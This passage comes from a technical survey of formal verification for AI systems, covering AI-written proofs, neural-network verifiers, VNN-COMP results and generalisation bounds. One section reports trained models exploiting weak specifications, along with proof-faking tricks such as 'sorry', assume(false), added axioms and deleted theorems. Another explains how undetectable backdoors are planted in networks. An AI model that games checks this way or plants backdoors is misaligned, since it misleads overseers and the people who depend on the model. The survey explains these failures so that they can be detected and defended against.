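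He also objects to the ratio of proof size to specification size. Comparing ratios makes sense only if the two quantities grow in proportion, and Matichuk and colleagues found in 2015 that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement proved. By that rule, a specification twice as long needs four times as much proof, so a larger system will have a worse ratio even if its team works equally well.

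The same problem affects any estimate for AI software. PyTorch, a library that many developers use to train neural networks, has more than a million lines of code, and it runs on top of compilers, GPU libraries and usually Linux, which has tens of millions. Scaling up seL4's 11 person-years to one million lines gives:

```
in proportion to size:          11 × (1,000,000 / 8,500)   ≈   1,300 person-years
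with the square of the size:    11 × (1,000,000 / 8,500)²  ≈ 152,000 person-years
```

The second line uses code length as a crude stand-in for specification length. The two answers differ by a factor of about 118, and which is closer depends on whether the software splits into independent parts. If proof effort grows as S², where S is the size of the specification, then k equal, independent parts take k × (S/k)² = S²/k. Splitting the million lines into 118 pieces of seL4's size would bring the estimate back to 1,300 person-years.

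Heiser says that seL4 cannot be split up like this, because almost everything in a microkernel depends on everything else. A machine-learning library should split more easily, since matrix multiplication and image resizing are largely independent. But nobody designed PyTorch for verification, and its GPU code involves rounding and thousands of simultaneous threads. Both estimates assume that people write the proofs.

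### An untrusted author

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, regardless of who wrote it, so a wrong proof from an AI model wastes only computing time. Unless the checker has a bug, a model that is wrong nine times out of ten is as safe to use as one that is always right, though it costs more to run.

The checker's error messages also show the model what is missing. In an example from *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026), a loop has confirmed that every array element before position i fits in 32 bits, and element i is separately known to fit. The goal is to prove that element j fits, for any j up to and including i. The model first applied the fact about earlier elements, and the proof assistant Rocq reported that it still had to prove "j < i", which does not follow, because j might equal i. The model then split the proof into the cases j < i and j = i, and Rocq accepted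 it after one more correction.

People still have to read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses, but they don't need to read the proof, however long it is.

### From benchmarks to a whole kernel

Early language models were poor at writing proofs. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-3.5 produced 520 errors on 579 theorems about distributed systems. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues) introduced the first very large benchmark, with 12,504 formal specifications. In vericoding, the model receives a specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the checker's errors after each one.

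| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Rust with Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an automatic solver, while a Lean proof has to supply more of the argument. Verus programs must also handle machine details such as numbers that grow too large to store. Most solutions need fewer than 100 lines of code, so the benchmark is weak evidence about large systems.

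AI at first had lower or mixed success with proofs from larger projects. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a specialised model proved 341 of 660 theorems from seL4, or 52 per cent. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that the best system on another benchmark, VeruSAGE, solved over 80 per cent of 849 tasks from eight verified Rust projects. Afonso and colleagues proved 60 per cent of 280 difficult statements about C programs, including parts of Linux, though some of the statements may be unprovable.

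Results on self-contained programs then improved quickly. The VeriContest benchmark, published in May 2026, consists of competitive-programming problems in Rust. One problem is to write a function that reverses the digits of an integer and returns 0 if the result does not fit in 32 bits. GPT-5.5, the best model at the time, wrote an acceptable proof for 14 per cent of the problems when given the specification and the code. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

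The two figures are not directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each Verus proof, while Opus 5.5 wrote its proofs in Lean and had tools, worked examples and up to 40 attempts at each. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, so the error messages helped a great deal. Published answers to the Verus task may have been in its training data. Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, a company that verifies software for customers, and say they don't yet know how far the result applies to customers' code.

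The largest program verified mostly by AI agents appears to be xv6, a Unix-like kernel used for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not written with verification in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it in 102 days using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). One of their theorems states that if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can only output "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. The theorem covers several processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment.

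The theorem is about the bytes that the processor runs, so the compiler is not in the trusted base. Proving it at that level involved a great deal of tedious detail. For example, the compiler had replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a 64-bit constant, and the proof had to show that this gives the same answer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one bug in the official model of the processor.

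The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, which is twelve times seL4's ratio. But it took about seven person-months even if both researchers worked on nothing else, compared with 11 person-years for seL4. The ratio of proof to code was already a misleading measure of effort, and it is even less informative when a machine writes the proof and nobody has to read it.

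xv6's theorem is stronger than seL4's original one in some respects, since it includes the start-up code, the assembly and the compiled program. It is weaker in others. It does not show that one program cannot learn another's data, which the seL4 team has proved, or that the system will ever respond. The people involved also did much more than press a button. They designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents came to about three times the length of their paper. The compiler proof described in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) also needed a person to guide the model.

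Heiser had written that he did not expect anyone to verify a system truly like seL4 at much lower cost any time soon. He could fairly reply that xv6 is a simpler kernel with fewer security properties. Still, a method that works on xv6 seems unlikely to fail completely on seL4.

AI may also reduce the effort of re-proving. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their entire development of 1.6 million lines from Rocq to Lean, which few teams would attempt by hand. Models do less well in specialised areas with few published examples. Shahriyar and colleagues found that leading models could not reliably write valid proofs for a library about real-time scheduling. Their own system, which looks up the library's documentation and works in stages, succeeded 45 per cent of the time.

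### How a checked proof can be worthless

A model that tries thousands of times to satisfy a checker may find a way to do so without doing the intended work. Suppose the specification for sort(A) requires the output to be a list of integers, to have the same length n as A, and to be in ascending order. This program meets it:

```
sort(A) = [0, 1, 2, …, n − 1]
```

The specification has to require each number to occur equally often in the input and output lists. Requiring only that every number in the output occur in A would exclude this program, but it would still allow an output of [0, 0, 1] when the input is [1, 0, 1]. Heiser, who uses this example, declined to write the equal-count condition formally because he was sure he would get it wrong.

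Training makes the problem worse if it rewards a model whenever the checker accepts. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models this way on Dafny tasks, and measured success rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. Inspection showed that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, and success on the new tasks rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

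Bad specifications are common in the vericoding benchmark even without such training. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions and found that the specification was too weak in roughly 9 per cent and poorly translated from another language in another 15 per cent. About a quarter of the sampled solutions had therefore proved something other than the intended property.

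A specification can also be vacuous, which means that it is true for a reason that has nothing to do with the program:

```
for every list A with length(A) < 0:  sort(A) is correct
```

No list has a negative length, so this is true of every sorting program, including incorrect ones. Finding one ordinary input that meets the condition would rule out this kind of mistake. The xv6 theorem has a milder version of the problem, because it only restricts which outputs are allowed, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the kernel and typed the command to confirm that it responds.

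Other tricks leave the specification unchanged and fake the proof. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, with a warning, and Dafny and Verus let a programmer write "assume(false)", from which anything follows. A model can also add the theorem as an axiom, or delete a theorem it cannot prove. These tricks are easy to catch automatically. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if the theorem statement was byte-for-byte unchanged and Lean reported no axioms beyond its three standard ones. The system in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) rejects unfinished proofs and checks for missing theorems, and it still proved everything its designers asked for.

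It is harder to be sure that a proof is about the right program. Serbanuta and colleagues had to translate Rust code into Lean before they could prove things about it. They ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the results always matched those of the original code. For the other 902 programs, the match depends on the translation software being correct. In 27 problems, the tools could not handle the code or specification as written, so the team changed it, for example by replacing a floating-point square root with a whole-number one. They give evidence that each change was harmless, but a user who runs the original code relies on that evidence as well as on the proof.

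### When the model writes the specification too

People who cannot write formal specifications may ask a model to do it. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification from a problem's description 48 per cent of the time. This was better than its score for proofs, but a wrong specification does more damage because the checker, which rejects wrong proofs, may well accept a correct proof that a program meets a wrong specification. If one model writes both the program and its specification, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, like the out-of-date behaviour that Intel's engineers found in both a chip design and its specification.

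VeriContest tests each specification on examples, checking that it accepts a set of correct answers and rejects a set of altered ones. For sorting, a useful altered case would be [0, 0, 1] as the answer to [1, 0, 1], because it is in order but doesn't contain the same numbers as the input. This is ordinary testing, and it isn't always possible. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate VeriContest's specifications before using them, and the tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restated versions. An AI agent individually reviewed another 169, but only 40 of a further 178.

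Experts also find specifications hard to write. Tan cites a project to check a major modern theorem in Lean, in which a team of mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate result, even though they knew exactly what they wanted to say.

Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with the parts of an AI system whose purpose someone can state precisely, such as matrix multiplication, compilers, routing code and the small checker in front of a large model. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI rely on proofs continuing to get easier to produce. Easier proofs don't help show that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because harm still has no mathematical definition. If a company also asks the proof-writing model for that definition, people still have to decide whether it is the right one, because a proof checker can't.

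## Proving properties of a trained network

The theorem about inference code states that run(θ, x) equals f_θ(x) for all weights θ. It therefore holds whether the network brakes for pedestrians or accelerates towards them. Showing which of these a car's network does requires a proof about that network's weights.

Nobody chose those weights for a reason, so the proof cannot follow a designer's reasoning. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) add that a network has no interpretable parts that a person could reason about one at a time. Researchers therefore rely mostly on automatic tools that take all the weights as input.

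### The verification problem

A verifier receives a fixed network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It must either prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X, or find an x in X for which it is not. X is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper bound on each input number, and linear inequalities define Y.

Researchers most often study local robustness, the requirement from the attacks on MIPVerify that small changes to one chosen input never change the answer. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain in *The CAISAR Platform* that this property is well defined even for images and text, where a full specification is often impractical. But the requirement is modest, because a network that gives every image the same label satisfies it, and a proof about one photograph does not cover any other.

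A specification can also compare two networks. One of Alberti and colleagues' examples requires two networks to give answers within 0.125 of each other for every allowed input, which would be useful to someone replacing a large network with a smaller one. They also warn that software often rescales an input before the network receives it. If the specification omits that step, the proof covers different inputs from the ones users supply.

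Stronger results are possible when the inputs have a clear meaning. Daggitt and colleagues consider a car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, a network receives the latest sensor reading s′ of the car's distance from the centre of the road, along with the previous reading s, and outputs a change in velocity c. The property required of the network is:

```
if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25
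```

Substituting this into the car's equations of motion makes the old position and velocity cancel out:

```
next position = change in wind − 2 · (new sensor error)
                + (old sensor error) + (c + 2s′ − s)
```

The wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, so the next position is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 units from the centre. The next sensor reading is then below 3.25, so the same argument works for every later step and the car never leaves the road. A verifier proves the property of the network, and a proof assistant checks the rest of the argument. Daggitt and colleagues carried this out in four proof assistants and did something similar for a medical device.

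### Why no method is always fast

Most verifiers focus on networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(z, 0). In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

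The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit can test this condition:

```
ReLU(c − a − b)
```

The result is 1 when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the only values that break the condition, and 0 otherwise. Adding up one such unit per condition gives a network that outputs 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but two more units per variable can detect this, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes the sum and all of these differences zero would solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

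Each ReLU unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input z. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But n units have 2^n combinations of states. Katz and colleagues worked on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and so about 10^90 combinations.

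Like Rice's theorem, this result limits what a method can do across all cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. The original verification of the ACAS Xu networks took between seconds and days per property, and some attempts never finished. The best tools now settle all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes each.

### Bounds and branching

Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating limits on the output. Take this small network, with x between 0 and 1:

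```
y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)
```

Neither ReLU receives a negative number, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x. Interval bounds, the simplest verification method, carry the range of x through the network step by step, as in the TorchLean example:

```
ReLU(x + 1)  is between 1 and 2
ReLU(x)      is between 0 and 1
y            is between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2
```

Reaching 0 would require x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. The method no longer tracks that both terms use the same x.

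Relaxation replaces the exact set of outputs with a larger set that is easier to calculate. If everything in the larger set is acceptable, so is everything the network can output. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to output the unacceptable values. Here the interval from 0 to 2 is enough to prove that y is never negative, but not that y is at least 0.5, although this is also true.

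Splitting the range of x in half helps:

| Range of x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Every x is in one of the two halves, so y is at least 0.5. This method, called branch-and-bound, calculates bounds for each case, sets aside the cases where the bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. To prove that y is at least 0.99 this way, the verifier needs 100 pieces. That is easy with one input, but a small colour image has 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each one gives 2^3072 pieces.

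A better relaxation can make splitting unnecessary. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes, which describe each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns. For example, if x is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1, then x + 1 is 1.5 + 0.5e, and subtracting x from x + 1 gives exactly 1. Multiplying by weights and adding introduces no error, so the only errors come from nonlinear units such as ReLU.

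To see what happens at a bend, let x run from −1 to 1 instead. ReLU(x) is now sometimes off and sometimes on, and no single straight line describes it. The verifier can enclose it between two lines. For any slope a from 0 to 1:

```
a · x  ≤  ReLU(x)  ≤  (x + 1)/2
```

Since x + 1 is never negative here, y is x + 1 − ReLU(x), and the lower line gives an upper bound on y of 1 + (1 − a) · x. With a = 0, this bound is at most 2. With a = 1, it is 1, which is the true maximum of y. Every slope a from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for good slopes by trial and error. A poor choice makes the bound looser but cannot produce a false proof.

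In a large network, the gaps between these lines add up from layer to layer. The verifier then picks a unit that could be on or off and treats the two states as separate cases. The unit's output is a straight line in each case, so the bounds get tighter. Splitting every unit gives the exact answer, but it may require checking all 2^n combinations of states for n units.

The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, works in this way and handles many cases at once on a graphics processor. It improves the slopes with the kind of gradient method used in training, and adds inequalities that rule out some combinations of unit states. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers, which record the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it. Many tools first attack the network to look for a counterexample, since a single one disproves the property.

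### The 2026 competition

Developers compare their tools at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. The latest had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eight teams took part the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each tool ran on a single rented cloud machine.

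α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six groups of problems show how uneven that success is:

| Networks | Weights | Time per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
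| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The problems for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel leaves most of the network's units firmly on or off, which makes the proof easier. The ACAS Xu networks are 10,000 times smaller, but their properties cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. A claim to have verified a large network is therefore hard to judge without knowing which inputs the proof covers.

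The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. The 100-class and vision-transformer problems excluded images on which a simple method could already prove robustness, so an ordinary sample would be easier. But many networks in the competition were trained in a way that makes proofs easier and lowers accuracy. One classifier for ten types of object labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it correct and robust on 66.0 per cent when each colour value could change by 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained for changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

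### Whether the verifiers are right

A verifier is usually a complicated program, and it can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample and accept the counterexample if it violates the property. They can therefore catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer.

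Two groups of problems test directly for false proofs. One consists of 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable logic puzzles converted into networks as described above. The other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track. α,β-CROWN received one, on the hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT, which placed second and third, received none.

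The published penalty totals combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so a penalty doesn't always mean a false proof. Agate had 955 penalties, and its developer blames the poor result partly on a bug that garbled its counterexamples. SobolBox, the only openly unsound tool, received two penalties. It samples inputs and reports a property as proved if the outputs it found all look acceptable, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof.

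The vision-transformer problems show how a false proof could go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but the designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored close to full marks.

Vibecheck's developers had Claude Code write it over two months, which raises the related question of whether users can trust its answers. A small checker can test a proof in Lean, but a verifier's answer normally comes with nothing such a checker could test, so users have to trust the whole program, whoever wrote it. A verifier can avoid this by outputting a proof that a simpler program can check. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, supports this approach and can check bounds from an outside verifier against the network's definition in Lean.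 Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but tools do not yet have to supply them.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks most tools were built for. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then divides by a sum of exponentials. Each operation needs its own relaxation, which adds to the error. Memory is also a limit, because the usual verification programs must fit the weights and all the coefficients of the bounds onto one graphics processor, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They have adapted methods from the training of large models to spread the work over several processors.

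The vision transformers in the 2026 competition are very small, with only two or three layers. They sort small images into ten classes with about 60 per cent accuracy. Their designers also replaced one standard operation with another that is easier to verify. The property to be proved is that the predicted class stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

The sentence classifiers in the competition come closer to language. Some must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The designers wrote many paraphrases of each question, drew the smallest box containing the resulting points, and asked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The answer was yes for 418 of the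 1,080 boxes.

Such a proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Counterexamples are hard to interpret, since a misclassified point in a box may not match any sentence a person could write.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for a complete language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. The method tries to certify that the model's top choice for the next token, out of 50,257, stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt shift by up to 0.002. It succeeded for 40 per cent of 50 prompts, but this figure depends on a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54 per cent, but random samples and attacks showed that some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no false certificates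 in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is useful evidence but not a proof, because nothing shows that a factor of 2 is always enough.

The property is also far from what users care about. A shift of 0.002 may be too small to correspond to changing any word, and people who try to make a chatbot misbehave can write anything. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they could add about 10^90 different 20-token sequences to a prompt. No published proof appears to establish a broad claim about a current commercial language model's answers, such as that it never reveals a password.

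### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The tools above treat a network as a list of numbers. Another approach starts from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights carry out a task. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) to prove how often a network is right over all its possible inputs.

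Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest number in a short list. In the main experiment, each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can try them all and find each model's exact accuracy, which is about 99.9 per cent on average. But the work grows exponentially with the length of the list, and for ten numbers there would be about 10^18 lists.

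A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the network works. The attention head attends mostly to the larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. The network is therefore right whenever the push towards the largest number outweighs the combined push from the others. A program can group the lists by a few features, such as the largest number and the last one, and assume the worst about everything else in each group. The work then grows with 64^3, or about 262,000, instead of 64^4. A mathematical argument shows that the resulting accuracy figure never exceeds the true accuracy.

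This proof guarantees an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Gross and colleagues tried 102 variants, measuring the length of a proof by the computation needed to check it. Proofs that avoided even the 64^3 step guaranteed about 80 per cent at best, and some of the shortest only about 30 per cent. The networks were just as accurate, but a shorter proof covers less of the network and relies on pessimistic assumptions about the rest. For proofs of similar length, a more faithful explanation of the network gave a better guarantee.

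The main difficulty is noise. Besides the pattern that produces the network's behavior, trained weights contain many small irregularities with no simple description. Suppose a calculation adds up 1,000 of these, each as likely to be +0.01 as −0.01. Their sum will typically be about 0.3 in size, but a proof that doesn't examine them one by one has to allow for a sum as large as 10. The same gap arises at every layer, so in a deeper network the guarantee soon becomes too loose to be useful. This is one reason some researchers want to replace proofs with careful estimates.

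A follow-up by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two ways of reordering five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that runs three times as fast as trying every case, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, even though those explanations had seemed convincing. A failed proof can therefore show that an explanation is incomplete.

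*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applies a related idea to parts of larger models. The method extracts the part of a transformer that seems to perform one task, then uses a solver to check claims about it, such as whether it matches a simple description. These claims cover only a finite list of inputs and a chosen set of possible answers, so they don't establish how the model responds to other prompts.

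All of these tasks have a right answer with a one-line definition. Most of what a language model does has no such definition, so the guarantee would have no standard for accuracy.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The contractor might add a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the bank may be unable to find the backdoor.

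One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered network checks the least significant digits of the application for a valid signature. It reverses its decision if it finds one and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an application that the two versions treat differently. No practical amount of testing will do this if digital signatures are secure, as online banking already assumes. But an inspector who can read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

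Their other main construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The contractor draws these numbers from a slightly distorted distribution, then trains the rest of the network honestly on the bank's data. Telling the distorted numbers from ordinary ones is as hard as solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient method can do, though nobody has proved this. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, under a different assumption.

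This limits verification as well as inspection. In a network with such a backdoor, almost every input is close to one that the network gets wrong, so a sound verifier can't prove the network robust. If a fast verifier could prove that honestly trained networks of the same type are robust, anyone could detect the backdoor by checking whether the verifier succeeded, which contradicts the theorem. Fast verifiers must therefore fail on the honestly trained networks too, even if those networks are robust. NP-completeness implies only that some networks are hard to verify, whereas this result shows that ordinary members of a whole family are.

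The theorem is about what happens as networks grow, so a slow, exhaustive verifier can still succeed on a small one. The construction for hiding a backdoor from inspectors also doesn't cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, as it does in today's language models. Such networks may still contain backdoors, and inspectors may be unable to find them.

A company that trains its own network is in a much better position than the bank, because the contractor's attack depends on choosing the random numbers. Proving that the contractor ran the correct training program on the correct data would not help the bank, since the contractor does run it correctly in the second construction. The earlier theorem about training code holds for all starting weights θ_0 and all random seeds r, including malicious ones, so the bank also needs evidence that θ_0 and r were chosen fairly. For example,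 the bank could supply the seed itself after the contractor has committed to the program. A company that starts from weights somebody else trained does not fully control θ_0, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor can be built to survive further training.

Control over the program and the random numbers rules out this attack, but it doesn't show that the network behaves well. The network may have learned something harmful from its training data, whether or not anyone tampered with that data.

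## What can be proved about the learning process

A verification tool needs a network's weights, so nobody can run one until training has finished. A guarantee given before then has to be about the learning procedure, whatever weights it produces. Statisticians have theorems of this kind, which bound how often a trained system will be wrong on new examples. These bounds hold with high probability, not certainty, because the training examples may happen to be misleading.

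### Probably approximately correct

Suppose a company trains a network to separate genuine invoices from fraudulent ones, using m examples drawn at random from some distribution D. The network's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from D. Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, this error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples.

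In the simplest version, the learner chooses from a finite set H of possible networks, at least one of which is right about every example. The learner returns any network that makes no mistakes on the training data. The PAC bound then holds if

```
m ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε
```

A network with an error above ε gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m training examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such networks, so the probability that any of them gets every training example right is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

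A billion 16-bit weights contain 16 billion bits, so |H| is 2^16,000,000,000 and ln|H| is about 11.1 billion. With ε = 0.01 and δ equal to one in a million, the formula gives:

```
m ≥ ( 11,100,000,000 + 14 ) / 0.01  ≈  1.1 trillion independent examples
```

The high confidence adds only 14 to the numerator, nearly all of which comes from the number of networks the learner could have returned.

Real data also contain mislabelled and ambiguous examples, so usually no network fits perfectly. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a standard bound that drops this assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network h satisfies:

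```
error on D − error on the training data  ≤  √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / 2m )
```

Here P(h) is the share of belief someone gives network h before seeing the data, and the shares add up to at most 1. If all the networks get equal shares, keeping the gap below 0.01 takes about 55 trillion examples.

### Paying for the file instead of the weights

The shares can be unequal. Someone can fix a file format in advance and give each network a share of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the network's compressed file. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 · L, so a network with a billion weights counts as simple if it compresses to a short file.

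*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent can consult a validation set any number of times, then pass on what it learned in a message of at most B tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are at most V^(B+1) possible messages. For a limit of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 50,000 validation examples, the gap is at most about 11 percentage points, with the same δ as before. The bound covers the model that someone builds from the message, not the agent's original model.

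These bounds hold for every network at once, however the learner found it. A training program with bugs gets the same bound as a verified one if it produces a network with the same training error and file length. The company knows the formula before training, but it can calculate the bound only afterwards, when it knows those two numbers.

The best recent results come from small adjustments to existing models. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, studied judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. They froze an existing judge and trained a very small set of extra numbers. For a judge with 8 billion weights, the smallest set takes 80 bits. The formula above turns file lengths into gaps, here at 95 per cent confidence:

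| Adjustment | Labelled examples | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 300,567 | 1 percentage point |
| 80 bits | 792 | 19 percentage points |
| 800,000 bits | 300,567 | 96 percentage points |

The last row is the shortest file that Lamb and colleagues report for LoRA, the usual way of adjusting a model, on the larger dataset. Its bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing useful. With a somewhat tighter formula, the compact adjustments gave guaranteed error rates of at most 16.9 to 22.6 per cent on that dataset, across five judges. A safety judge that may be wrong about one answer in five or six is not very reassuring. Compression also raised the judges' measured error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points compared with LoRA.

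The frozen judge doesn't loosen the bound because the calculation assumes that the judge doesn't depend on the labelled examples. The datasets are public, so an auditor should ask whether the developer had already trained the judge on them.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a 4-billion-weight model that learned from automatically checked answers. They trained a large adjustment to the model in the ordinary way, trained a tiny one to imitate it, and rounded each number in the tiny one to one of five values. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. It still exceeded the original model's accuracy in all four areas, so the training provably taught the model something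 that carries over to new questions.

### Bounds for whole language models

Bounds for a language model's initial training are much looser. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Tokens in a text depend on one another, and there are far fewer documents than weights. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead of documents and reported non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion weights.

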